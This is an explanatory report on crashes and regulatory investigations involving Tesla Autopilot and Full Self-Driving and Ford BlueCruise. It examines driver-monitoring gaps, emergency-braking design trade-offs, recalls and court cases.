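Drivers of other cars get distracted too. In another study, IIHS and MIT lent 29 people a Volvo S90 for four weeks. They ate, groomed themselves and used electronic devices more often with the Volvo's Level 2 system than without it, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024). One group was distracted for more than 30 percent of the time they used the system.

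### What drivers learn from reminders

An alert during a drive might work like the telephone call that revived Mackworth's observers. Mueller and colleagues tested something close to this by lending Model 3s for a month to 14 people who had never used a Level 2 system and giving each about 90 minutes of training. The drivers covered 12,161 miles on Autopilot and received 3,858 reminders. Only 72 went beyond the first, silent stage. Sixteen ended in a lockout, and one driver accounted for 12 of those.

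By the fourth week, drivers were getting 26 percent more first-stage reminders per thousand miles than in the first week, or about one every three miles, but the rate of escalated warnings had fallen by 64 percent. Drivers had learned how long they could ignore the car before it escalated. In the moments around each reminder, they also looked away from the road more and spent more time on other activities, and the share of time with both hands off the wheel rose by 33 percentage points. They responded to reminders no faster than they had at the start of the month, and they took their hands off the wheel again sooner.

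Anyone judging the system by its escalated warnings would have concluded that drivers were becoming more attentive. The researchers drew a more hopeful lesson, that drivers adapt to whatever a system enforces, so a system that enforced watching the road might teach them to watch it. That seems plausible, but the researchers did not test it. The sample was also small (14 drivers, 12 of them men), and the researchers analysed behaviour only in the seconds around each reminder. Drivers may have been getting used to the car itself, which was as new to them as Autopilot.

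### The recall and the doubts about it

NHTSA discussed its findings with Tesla in late 2023. On December 12, Tesla filed recall 23V838, covering all 2,031,220 cars with Autopilot in the United States. Tesla accepted in its notice that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse".

The remedy was a software update. According to Teslarati, it added checks on the driver when Autosteer was in use outside controlled-access highways or approaching traffic controls, and it suspended Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to show they were paying attention. Tesla did not restrict Autosteer to the kinds of road it was designed for.

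On the day it closed EA22002, NHTSA opened a new investigation, RQ24009, into whether the remedy worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites crashes of updated cars and concerns raised by preliminary tests. It also notes that owners had to opt in to one part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. Tesla had released other updates that seemed to address the same problems, and NHTSA wanted to know why they were not part of the recall. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that in one set of tests with the cabin camera covered, NHTSA could find no difference in when the warnings started before and after the update.

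NHTSA had identified 20 crashes of the three main types in updated cars. The update therefore did not end the problem, but the count is weak evidence of whether it reduced such crashes. NHTSA had counted 216 of them in the year of filings to August 2023, or about 80 per four and a half months, which is the longest any car could have been driven with the update. The comparison is rough because cars received the update at different times and some reports may not yet have arrived.

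By the end of 2025, 2,007,492 cars had received the remedy, almost 99 percent of those recalled, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That is an unusually high completion rate. As of December 2026, NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion on whether the remedy works.

### The Key Largo crash

A jury considered similar questions in *Benavides v. Tesla*. On the evening of April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S along Card Sound Road in Key Largo, Florida, a two-lane rural road with little lighting. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) describes the crash. Autopilot was on and had limited the car to 45 mph, but McGee was pressing the accelerator and had reached 62 mph. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign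 at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered severe injuries.

McGee later agreed that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds at 62 mph. The car's sensors detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but the car did not warn him or brake. About 1.65 seconds before impact, Autopilot shut itself off with a visual alert.

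About a minute earlier, the car had displayed a message telling McGee that cruise control would not brake while he was pressing the accelerator. Unlike the drivers who inadvertently cancelled the steering while the speed control stayed on, McGee stopped cruise control from braking while the car continued to steer. A similar partial override may have contributed to a crash in Texas, where a Model 3 driver pressed the accelerator fully and hit a house, killing a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that the driver had overridden Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

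McGee testified that he knew the car was not self-driving and that stopping at signs was his job. He also believed that Autopilot would stop for a parked car. Evidently, a driver can know he is responsible and still be wrong about what the car will do.

### The case against Tesla

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible and McGee 67 percent. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. Insurance Journal describes the verdict as the first by a federal jury on a fatal crash involving Autopilot.

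The plaintiffs argued that the car had three design defects: Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on unsuitable roads, did not use a camera to monitor them, and did not make the car brake automatically for hazards outside its lane. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) summarizes these claims while arguing against them. Tesla's own manual supported the first claim, since it said Autosteer was only for highways and limited-access roads. After an earlier fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, the NTSB had recommended that manufacturers limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to sense whether drivers were engaged. It sent the recommendations to six manufacturers, including Tesla, which did not reply.

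McGee's record was probably the most damaging evidence. In the three months he had owned the car, it had locked him out of Autopilot 23 times for inattention. After a lockout, he often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and switched Autopilot on again. On the day of the crash, he had already had one lockout and five audible warnings. Tesla recorded all this but did little to restrict him. Mary Cummings, one of the plaintiffs' experts, thought the measures in the 2023 recall would probably have prevented the crash, because the car would have suspended him from using Autopilot.

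### Tesla's defence and the appeal

Tesla's strongest argument is that the crash could have happened without Autopilot. Drivers reached for dropped phones long before Autopilot existed, and other drivers had run the same stop sign without it. Cummings conceded that she could not know whether McGee would have used his phone in a car without Autopilot. In its motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) said its tests had shown that even the most advanced cars of 2019 could not have avoided the crash at McGee's speed, and that no car would have stopped while its driver was pressing the accelerator. The parties disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had disabled automatic emergency braking. The plaintiffs' other expert, Alan Moore, never concluded that the emergency brakes should have activated.

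The U.S. Chamber of Commerce adds that braking for objects outside the lane would also have been dangerous, since a car that brakes for a false alarm may be hit from behind. Uber gave a similar reason for delaying its emergency braking in Tempe. The Chamber also warns that verdicts like this one will discourage manufacturers from adding safety features, because a company that offers some assistance becomes liable for not offering more.

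These are good answers to the claim about braking. They are less convincing about the lockouts, because a software change could have kept Autopilot off after a driver shifted into Park and back, without a better sensor. That change would have kept Autopilot off during McGee's final trip, although nobody can be sure that he would then have left the phone on the floor.

Florida allows punitive damages only for misconduct comparable to manslaughter. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which supports Tesla, argues that this rules them out for a company that met industry standards, took steps to reduce misuse and bore a minority of the fault. It relies heavily on *Tesla v. Banner*, a 2025 decision in which a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages in another Autopilot case. Tesla says that even if punitive damages are allowed, state law caps them at three times its share of the compensation,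 or about $128 million.

In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom rejected Tesla's request to overturn the verdict. She held that the trial evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla had complained that the plaintiffs misled jurors with a false story of a cover-up of crash data. But Electrek reported that the judge sanctioned the company in October 2025 for "willful" violations, after an independent researcher recovered data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist.

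Tesla has appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit. Its supporters filed briefs in July 2026, and the appeal appears to be still pending. The punitive award looks more vulnerable than the finding of partial fault, given *Banner*. Tesla has settled other cases before trial, including the one over the California fire truck. The judge in that case had called the name "Autopilot" misleading and allowed a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation to proceed.

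## Ford BlueCruise: a driver-monitoring camera that missed distraction

Ford's BlueCruise uses a camera to check where the driver is looking, which Autopilot's steering-wheel sensor could not do. In two crashes eight days apart in early 2024, Ford Mustang Mach-Es in BlueCruise's hands-free mode hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph. The crashes killed three people, none of them in the Fords. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked, and neither driver steered away. The monitoring system classified both drivers as attentive in the last five seconds before impact.

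### How the camera measures attention

The camera sits on top of the steering column and faces the driver. Software estimates where the driver is looking from the position of the head and eyes, then assigns the gaze to a zone such as the windshield, the instruments, the central screen or the footwell. Only a gaze in the windshield zone counts as watching the road.

If the driver looks away from the road for five seconds straight, the car shows a warning and sounds a chime. If the driver is looking at the instruments, the chime comes three seconds after the visual warning. The car then adds a continuous sound and an alert the driver can feel. Finally, it brakes to about 6 mph or to a stop.

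The timer resets whenever the camera detects the driver looking at the windshield, even for 0.2 seconds. A driver who repeatedly looked away for 4.9 seconds and then glanced up for 0.2 seconds could therefore complete a whole journey without a warning while watching the road about 4 percent of the time.

The NTSB still considered the camera an improvement on checking the steering wheel alone. It also approved of Ford limiting the hands-free mode to highways the company had mapped, a kind of restriction the agency had urged on Tesla and others years earlier. According to CBT News, these roads make up 97 percent of the US and Canadian highways that have no intersections or traffic signals.

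Ford did not design the camera to detect drowsiness or drunkenness. A separate feature uses unsteady steering as a sign of drowsiness, so it works only when the driver, rather than BlueCruise, is steering.

### San Antonio: glances that reset the timer

On the night of February 24, 2024, a 44-year-old man was driving a Ford Mach-E home to Houston on Interstate 10, following directions on the central screen to a charging station. A Honda CR-V was stopped in the middle lane, probably with some of its rear lights on. The NTSB could not establish why it had stopped, though its driver's blood alcohol was nearly four times the level at which Texas presumes impairment. The Mach-E hit the Honda at 74.7 mph and killed the Honda's driver.

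The road was straight and lit, and the Honda would have been visible for about 1,300 feet, or 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. The camera system recorded where the Ford's driver looked during the last five:

| Seconds before impact | Looking at | Duration (seconds) | Distance covered (metres) | Timer at end of glance (alert at 5.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Screen | 1.4 | 47 | At least 1.4 |
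| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road | 0.4 | 13 | 0 |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Screen | 1.6 | 53 | 1.6 |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | 0.4 | 13 | 0 |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Screen | 1.0 | 33 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road | 0.2 | 7 | 0 |

He spent four of these five seconds looking at the screen. But each look at the road reset the timer, and his longest complete glance at the screen lasted 1.6 seconds, less than a third of the time required for an alert. At 33.4 metres per second, the car covered about 53 metres (175 feet) during that glance.

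All three glances were shorter than the two-second maximum that NHTSA's guidelines for in-car screens recommend for a single glance away from the road, but the driver could take in too little between them. The NTSB cites laboratory studies in which people could often spot a sudden hazard after less than half a second of driving footage, if half of the scenes contained one. When only 1 percent of scenes did, people missed 57 percent of the hazards. A driver on a nearly empty highway at night is much closer to the 1 percent case. A stopped car is also hard to recognize in a brief look, because the driver has to see it growing larger to tell that it isn't moving with the traffic.

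The car had sounded alerts 29 seconds and 8 seconds before impact, each after the driver had looked away for at least five and possibly eight seconds. Including the final four seconds, the driver looked away for a total of 14 to 20 seconds. The NTSB assigns that total to the last 30 seconds before impact, although the first long glance must have begun earlier.

The second alert came about 270 metres from the Honda, which was in clear view. The driver presumably looked up, since the warnings did not escalate, but he was soon looking at the screen again. So even though the alert sounded in time, it did not make him notice the hazard. He told police that he "saw a black thing, and that's about all". He later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road.

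### Philadelphia: a phone in the line of sight

A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane of Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. At 3:16 a.m. on March 3, a Mach-E hit the Elantra at 72 mph. Both men died, one of whom had been standing beside the cars while the other was getting out.

The Mach-E had alerted its driver, a 23-year-old woman, for looking away 26 seconds before the crash. For the last five seconds, the system recorded that she was looking through the windshield and, with high confidence, that she was attentive. But a still image from two seconds before impact shows her holding a dark, rectangular object near the top of the steering wheel. The NTSB concluded that she was probably using a phone. Her phone records show no call or text at that moment, and investigators never got access to the phone, so they don't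 know what she was doing with it.

In November 2024, investigators put a stand-in driver in a parked Mach-E and matched his posture to the image. He looked at a six-inch phone held on top of the wheel in two orientations. Both times, the system classified his gaze as on the windshield. When he looked at the same spot without the phone, the system correctly classified his gaze as on the instruments.

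The software estimates the direction of a driver's gaze, and the phone lay in almost the same direction as the road. The camera, mounted on the steering column, could not see what was blocking the driver's view between the top of the wheel and the windshield. The test, done with one person in a parked car, shows that the monitoring has this gap but not how often drivers exploit it.

Better phone detection would not help with automation bias. The NTSB cites research by Victor and colleagues (2018) on drivers who saw a hazard ahead but expected the car to handle it.

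The Philadelphia driver was also drunk. The NTSB estimated her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, roughly twice the level at which Pennsylvania presumes impairment, and thought cannabis might have worsened her impairment. It is therefore hard to say how much the phone mattered, because she might have reacted too late even if she had been looking at the road. Prosecutors charged her with DUI homicide, and Newsday reported in March 2026 that the case was still pending, with no trial date.

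Her speed left less time to react. The crash happened in a work zone with a 45 mph limit, on a curve that went over a slight crest. The Elantra would have been in view for about 524 feet, which gives five seconds at 71 mph and nearly eight at 45. The car that swerved out of the way just ahead of her may have hidden the Elantra for part of that distance. The NTSB thought an attentive driver at the speed limit would probably have had time to see the Elantra and at least begin to avoid it.

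BlueCruise did little to keep her speed down. Ford offered cruise control that reads speed-limit signs and adjusts the car's speed, but drivers did not have to use it with BlueCruise. They could also set it to as much as 20 mph over the limit, which would have allowed 65 mph here. The car was going faster than that, so the feature must have been off. The hands-free mode also kept working in the work zone, because the lane markings were clear and the narrowed lanes were still wide enough.

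### Why neither car braked

The Mach-E had two features that could have slowed it for a vehicle ahead: adaptive cruise control, which is part of BlueCruise, and automatic emergency braking, which was switched on in both cars.

Ford designed the cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles when the car is going faster than 65 mph, as both Fords were. Ford defined a stationary vehicle as one the sensors had never registered as moving, so the cruise control can still respond if the car ahead brakes to a stop while the sensors are tracking it.

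The owner's manual said cruise control was not a collision-avoidance system, but it did not mention this rule. Drivers would have had trouble discovering it themselves. Someone who had often felt the car slow behind braking traffic could reasonably expect it to slow for a parked car too.

Emergency braking could work at any speed the car could reach, but only if the radar and the forward camera strongly agreed. The software scored its confidence in each detection from 0 to 5, and only a 5 would trigger the brakes. In Philadelphia, the sensors tracked a moving vehicle 2.0 and 1.8 seconds before impact, probably the car that had swerved. They then reported no vehicle ahead until 0.4 seconds before impact, when they detected a stationary one 49 feet away with a confidence score of 0. The camera had registered no threat, so this detection probably came from the radar alone.

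The software requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds before the crash, too late to help even if the driver heard it. In San Antonio, the module that stores this information did not record the crash. Other data show only that the software never requested emergency braking.

### False alarms and missed vehicles

Ford told the NTSB that it designed the cruise control this way to avoid false alarms. Radar is good at measuring the speed of a moving object, but it also picks up signs, overpasses and bridge abutments, and software can mistake these for stopped cars. The risk grows with distance, and a faster car has to identify hazards from further away. Ford said its approach was consistent with the rest of the industry's. It also said it did not expect current radar and camera systems to recognize a stationary vehicle with enough confidence at highway speed and at night.

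This problem is difficult because stopped cars are rare. In an invented example, a driver passes 100 signs and bridges an hour and meets a stopped car in the lane once in 1,000 hours. Software that mistook only one in 10,000 of those signs and bridges for a car would brake unnecessarily ten times for every stopped car. Unneeded stops can also be deadly. TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* concerns two Teslas that stopped completely on freeways before other vehicles hit them.

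False alarms are therefore a good reason to be cautious about hard braking, but a weaker reason to do nothing, since an unnecessary chime or gentle reduction in speed does much less harm. Ford did set a lower threshold for warnings than for braking. This made almost no difference in Philadelphia, because the system registered nothing ahead for more than a second and then detected the Elantra when it was 49 feet away. Unless the software had already filtered out earlier radar signals, which the data don't show, the system failed mainly because it detected the car too late, and a lower braking threshold would not have fixed that.

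Ford also chose how fast BlueCruise could go. The hands-free mode worked up to 80 mph, and the hands-required mode up to 113 mph. When Ford built these cars, US tests of emergency braking for a stopped vehicle went up to only 25 mph, and European ones to about 50 mph. The Mach-E did well in them, but those results were little evidence of how it would perform at 75 mph. Ford could have capped the hands-free mode at 65 mph, a speed at which its cruise control still responds to stationary vehicles. But a car doing 65 mph on a 70 mph highway may annoy its owner and hold up others, and a lower cap would not have guaranteed detection at night.

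A federal standard that applies to most new cars from September 2029 will require emergency braking to avoid a stopped vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph, including at night. Between 62 and 90 mph, the brakes only have to activate, but that could still make a crash much less severe. The NTSB calculated that a car traveling at 74 mph would hit the stopped vehicle at about 39 mph if it began braking at the distance needed to stop from 62. In one study of rear-end crashes, the risk of serious or fatal injury was about 76 percent at 74 mph and less than 1 percent at 39.

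Ford's reason seems sound for a car whose driver is watching the road, but it is much less convincing for a hands-free system that relies on the driver to avoid stopped vehicles and counts a 0.2-second glance as attention.

Cars using other systems have also crashed into stopped vehicles. In September 2026, NHTSA began investigating openpilot, driver-assistance software from comma.ai, after five such crashes killed three people and injured 11 (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*).

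### Recommendations and responses

The NTSB named the drivers' failure to respond as the probable cause of both crashes and linked it to overreliance on the automation. In San Antonio, it said the car's inability to detect the Honda contributed to the crash. In Philadelphia, it cited the driver's speeding and Ford's failure to tie BlueCruise to its speed-limiting feature.

The NTSB asked Ford to change the monitoring in new vehicles so that it adds up short glances away from the road, distinguishes looking at a phone from looking at the road, and warns drivers sooner. It also asked Ford to prevent drivers from turning off emergency braking while BlueCruise is running and to allow less speeding. It recommended that NHTSA require similar monitoring in all new Level 2 cars and better recording and reporting of crashes. The recommendations to Ford do not cover cars already on the road.

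The NTSB also asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines on Level 2 design, including maximum speeds based on what a system can handle and features that keep drivers involved. One such feature is shared steering, where the driver and the car steer together. The car keeps to its lane a little less precisely, and drivers who can feel this are less inclined to rely on it completely. This benefit depends on drivers keeping their hands on the wheel, so shared steering cannot help in a hands-free mode.

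Ford said it would give the recommendations "serious consideration", according to a CNN report carried by the television station KVIA. It pointed out that the NTSB had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". That is a fair description of how the cars behaved before impact, but it does little to defend the design, because Ford had built the timer to reset after 0.2 seconds and the cruise control to ignore stationary vehicles.

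AutoGuide's *Fatal Ford BlueCruise Crashes Caused By System's Glaring Limitations* reports the NTSB's view that even the latest versions of BlueCruise would not have prevented these crashes. Use of the system has meanwhile grown. Dnistran's *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* reports that drivers had passed 1 billion hands-free miles by the autumn of 2026.

NHTSA opened an investigation of BlueCruise in April 2024 and later upgraded it to an engineering analysis, a step it must take before it can seek a recall. In a 2025 letter to Ford, *Information Request ID EA25001-01*, NHTSA counted four frontal collisions, two of them fatal. As of December 2026, the agency does not appear to have announced a result.

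NHTSA has also moved slowly on standards for driver monitoring. In 2020 the NTSB asked NHTSA to develop them with SAE International, which never replied. NHTSA continued its own research and presented some initial results in November 2025. It also missed Congress's November 2024 deadline for a rule requiring all new cars to have technology to prevent impaired driving. It had planned to finish analysing public comments on the idea by November 2026, but had set no date for a proposed rule.

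### How Euro NCAP and IIHS test monitoring

European requirements are stricter. The European Union has required systems that warn distracted drivers in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026. Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings, goes further and requires eye tracking for its top scores. Its current criteria address all three of the weaknesses that the NTSB identified in the Fords:

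| | Mach-Es in the crashes | Euro NCAP criteria |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 seconds | Alert after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted together | Detected at 10 seconds in any 30 |
| Look at the road needed to reset the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Phone at the top of the wheel | Not detected | Must be detected |

Under these criteria, none of the San Antonio driver's last three looks at the road would have reset the count. The alert that came 8 seconds before impact would have come at least two seconds sooner, when the car was about 330 metres from the Honda.

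It is less clear whether the limit on repeated glances would have helped. The long glance before that alert and the final four seconds at the screen total 9 to 12 seconds, so a further warning might have come only in the last few seconds, or not at all. Much depends on where he looked between 8 and 5 seconds before impact, which the detailed record does not include. He had also gone back to the screen after two earlier alerts, so he might have ignored a third.

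The phone requirement is the most relevant to the Philadelphia crash because it covers roughly where the driver was holding the object. The camera's image showed part of the object, so better software might have recognized it without a second camera.

IIHS began rating the safeguards on Level 2 systems in March 2024. Its testers check how accurately a system tracks the driver's head and eyes, and whether it detects that the driver is holding a phone-sized rectangle. They also try to defeat hands-on-wheel checks, for example by attaching a weight to the steering wheel. IIHS and the magazine Consumer Reports both rated BlueCruise favourably against its competitors, although they disagreed about some other cars.

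## Tesla Full Self-Driving: late warnings in poor visibility

Ford's camera is meant to detect when a driver has stopped watching the road. A Level 2 driver also needs a warning when the car's sensors can no longer detect the road, which the car can give only if its software detects the problem. Since 2024, NHTSA has been investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving detects this problem and warns the driver in sun glare, fog and dust.

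Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a Level 2 system like Autopilot, but it also works on city streets, where it makes turns and responds to traffic lights. Tesla now calls it FSD (Supervised).

### Cameras without radar

In mid-2021 Tesla began switching its cars from a combination of cameras and radar to cameras alone, an approach it calls Tesla Vision. Fog or dust can hide a car from a camera, and a low sun can wash out the image. Radar is not affected by sun glare, and its radio waves pass through fog and dust much better than light does. According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, Tesla's engineers advised against removing the radar.

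There is a reasonable case for doing without radar. The radar in Ford's cars also picks up signs and bridges, and software that gets conflicting data from two sensors needs a rule for choosing between them. People also drive by sight alone, but someone who drives into fog usually realizes at once that they cannot see far, even if they then slow down too little. A car needs extra software to detect poor visibility.

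Tesla developed a "degradation detection" system and sent it to existing and new cars as a software update. The system is meant to recognize when conditions such as fog or glare have impaired the cameras' view, determine whether FSD can continue, and then warn the driver, who still has to take control. In July 2026 NHTSA asked Tesla, among many other things, how long the car takes to complete each of its steps (NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026)).

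At 60 mph, a car needs roughly 300 feet to stop, including the distance it travels during the about 1.5 seconds an alert driver takes to react. If dust cuts the cameras' useful range to 150 feet, a car at that speed reaches a stopped vehicle 1.7 seconds after first detecting it. A warning given only when the stopped vehicle appears is therefore too late. The software has to warn the driver or slow the car in response to the dust, before an obstacle appears.

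### Nine crashes

NHTSA opened a preliminary investigation, PE24031, in October 2024 after four Tesla crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian. On March 18, 2026, it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, EA26002, covering about 3.2 million cars. By then it had identified nine crashes in total, with no further deaths.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD again warned late or not at all. In each of these further crashes, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

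An attentive driver would presumably have noticed the fog or glare, but could not have told by looking through the windshield how well the cameras were working. A driver whose car has handled fog before may assume that the system is working if it gives no warning. NHTSA thinks the drivers may not have known that FSD was impaired, or that they were responsible for stepping in. Unlike its Autopilot analysis, NHTSA's findings on these crashes do not include how long each hazard was visible, so it is unclear how many of them an attentive driver could have prevented.

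The fatal crash happened on November 28, 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA under the Standing General Order seven months later, on June 27, 2024, and began developing an update to the detection system the next day. In 2025 the agency opened a separate inquiry into why Tesla had apparently not been reporting crashes promptly, according to ABC News' *Top auto regulator opens special probe* (2026).

Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. That does not necessarily mean the update would have prevented those three, and the analysis implies that it would have made no difference to the other six. NHTSA is concerned about the updated system as well as the original. In March it still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it. It also planned to analyse six more recent crashes that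 may be related.

The small number of crashes, nine in a fleet of 3.2 million cars, is poor evidence of how often the detection fails. As with Autopilot, the reports leave out failures that did not end in a crash. Tesla also told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying these crashes consistently, which the agency believes could have led to under-reporting. NHTSA has since asked for the miles driven on FSD each month, which it would need to work out a crash rate.

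### Tesla's claims and NHTSA's questions

On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla said it had developed "direct photon-counting", which it claimed eliminates the loss of performance in glare. The name suggests that the software works from the sensor's raw light readings instead of a processed picture. This could plausibly help with glare, because ordinary image processing can discard detail in very bright areas. It seems less likely to help much in thick fog or dust, which keeps light from the car ahead from reaching the camera. NHTSA has asked Tesla for a technical description, the test results, a list of the hardware and software versions that use it, and an assessment of whether it would have helped in each crash.

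The agency is also asking about the warning itself. A 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A silent message on a screen is easy to miss, as Autopilot's first-stage reminders showed. Tesla may still have had a good reason for the change, such as drivers ignoring the chime because it sounded so often.

Drivers who believe Tesla's publicity also have little reason to expect trouble in poor visibility or to take over. In its letter, NHTSA lists 15 examples of this publicity and asks whether each is accurate. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Elon Musk, the chief executive, responded to a post about FSD struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight by saying that it "can operate in all conditions". Tesla does state in a footnote on its website that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car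 autonomous.

Tesla had already given NHTSA a document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA considers it particularly relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of relying on cameras, and has asked for all related emails, test records and reports. The letter does not describe the document's contents, and the title alone proves little.

Tesla had until August 12, 2026, to answer the letter's 24 requests. NHTSA extended the deadline to September 23 for eight of them, including those on photon-counting, "Radar Saves Us" and the individual crashes (NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026)). As of December 2026, NHTSA does not appear to have sought a recall or closed the case. According to Electrek, the agency typically finishes an engineering analysis within 18 months, which would be by about September 2027 for this one.

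### Why software can miss its own failure

Some camera faults are fairly easy to detect. A dead camera sends no picture, and a patch of snow on the lens stays in the same place while the rest of the scene moves. Tesla had already released updates meant to reduce errors from snow or condensation on the cameras when NHTSA closed a separate investigation of the company's remote driving feature in 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026).

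Fog and dust are harder because they can produce an image that looks normal. Perception software usually attaches a confidence score to what it detects, but it calculates the score from the same image. If a dust cloud hides a truck, the camera may record a pale, empty stretch of road with no sign that anything is missing, and the software may classify the lane as clear with high confidence.

Engineers call a system calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. When it is 99 percent confident, for example, it should be right 99 percent of the time. But this is an average, so a calibrated system can still perform very poorly in rare conditions. Suppose that software reports a clear lane with 99 percent confidence on 10,000 occasions, 9,900 of them in good visibility and 100 in glare. If it is wrong 50 times in each condition, it is right 99 percent of the time and therefore perfectly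 calibrated overall, even though it is wrong half the time in glare.

Another approach, called out-of-distribution detection, uses a separate check to compare each new image with the kind of images used to train the software. If the new image is too different, the car treats the software's conclusions as unreliable, however high their confidence scores. This might help with something rare, like thick smoke from a wildfire. It seems less suited to glare and fog, which are common enough that the training images probably include plenty of both. A foggy image could therefore pass the check even if it shows too little of the road to drive by. The check could also flag many harmless images, such as one of an oddly painted truck on a clear day.

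With either method, engineers have to choose how much doubt should trigger a warning, and they face the same trade-off between false alarms and missed hazards that Ford faced with automatic braking. If a car sounded an alert whenever the sun was near the horizon, drivers would learn to ignore it. NHTSA has asked how many correct warnings, false alarms and missed cases Tesla's detectors produce, and what Tesla has changed since April 2023 to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility. The answers could show whether reducing false alarms led to more missed dangers.

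A second kind of sensor would help because the same conditions are unlikely to disable both. If radar detects a vehicle where the cameras show an empty road, at least one of them is wrong, and the car could warn the driver without determining which, provided its software is designed to use the disagreement. In the Philadelphia crash, the Ford's radar probably detected the stopped Elantra just before impact when its camera had not, but the emergency braking required both sensors to detect the car. Tesla lost a possible check on its cameras when it removed radar, but keeping it would not have guaranteed a warning.

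FSD also makes mistakes when its view is clear and there is no degradation to detect. In October 2025 NHTSA opened another inquiry, PE25012, into traffic violations by cars using FSD, mostly running red lights or entering opposing lanes. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) counts 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 injuries and no deaths. Some cars apparently stopped at a red light and then drove into the junction, and some changed into an opposing lane with little warning to the driver. NHTSA is examining whether drivers have time to respond to such unexpected moves. By December complaints had risen from 44 to 62, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025).

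### The override in Katy, Texas

The drivers in the visibility crashes could have overridden FSD but may not have known they needed to. In Katy, near Houston, however, a car killed someone after its driver had overridden FSD.

NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary report, describes the crash. At about 8:03 p.m. on June 19, 2026, a 44-year-old driver was alone in a 2025 Model 3 on Rose Hollow Lane, a residential street with a 30 mph limit. The driver had engaged FSD. The street ends at a junction where traffic must turn right, but the car went straight on and hit a house at more than 70 mph, killing Martha Avila, 76, who was standing in the front room. It was daylight, the weather was clear and the road was dry, so there is no sign that poor visibility contributed.

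Data from the car show that the driver had pressed the accelerator to 100 percent, which overrode FSD. Ashok Elluswamy, the head of Tesla's AI work, had said the same on social media three days after the crash. He also said that the car was going 73 mph and that the driver was still pressing the accelerator after the impact (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

The data show how far the accelerator was pressed but not why. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* reports that the driver told police he had passed out, and that his phone contained searches for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough". An unconscious driver's foot can still press the accelerator, and a conscious driver can mistake the accelerator for the brake. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause, so The Next Web overstates the agency's findings when it summarizes them as saying that the driver,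 and not FSD, caused the crash. The NTSB also has not said what FSD would have done at the junction without the driver's input, although FSD would presumably have slowed down.

The accelerator overrides the software for good reason, since a driver may need to get off a railroad crossing where the software has stopped the car, or out of the path of a truck. But a pedal sensor measures only how far the pedal has moved, so it cannot distinguish a deliberate press from a mistaken one or a press by a driver who has collapsed. The drivers who accidentally cancelled Autopilot's steering had a similar problem, because the car treated their turn of the wheel as a command.

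Tesla could program the car to limit its speed when someone floors the accelerator on a 30 mph street that is about to end. But the car would sometimes overrule a driver who was right, relying on the same cameras and software whose errors the driver is there to correct. A limit is easier to justify if a camera facing the driver also shows closed eyes or a slumped head, because that evidence does not depend on how the software interprets the road.

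## Handing control back on request: Level 3 cars

A Level 3 car lets the driver look away from the road, so a good handover depends first on the car detecting that it is reaching its limits, alerting the driver, and continuing to drive safely until the driver is ready. The main international rules for this are in *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers cars that drive themselves in a motorway lane. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot was one of the first systems on sale to meet them.

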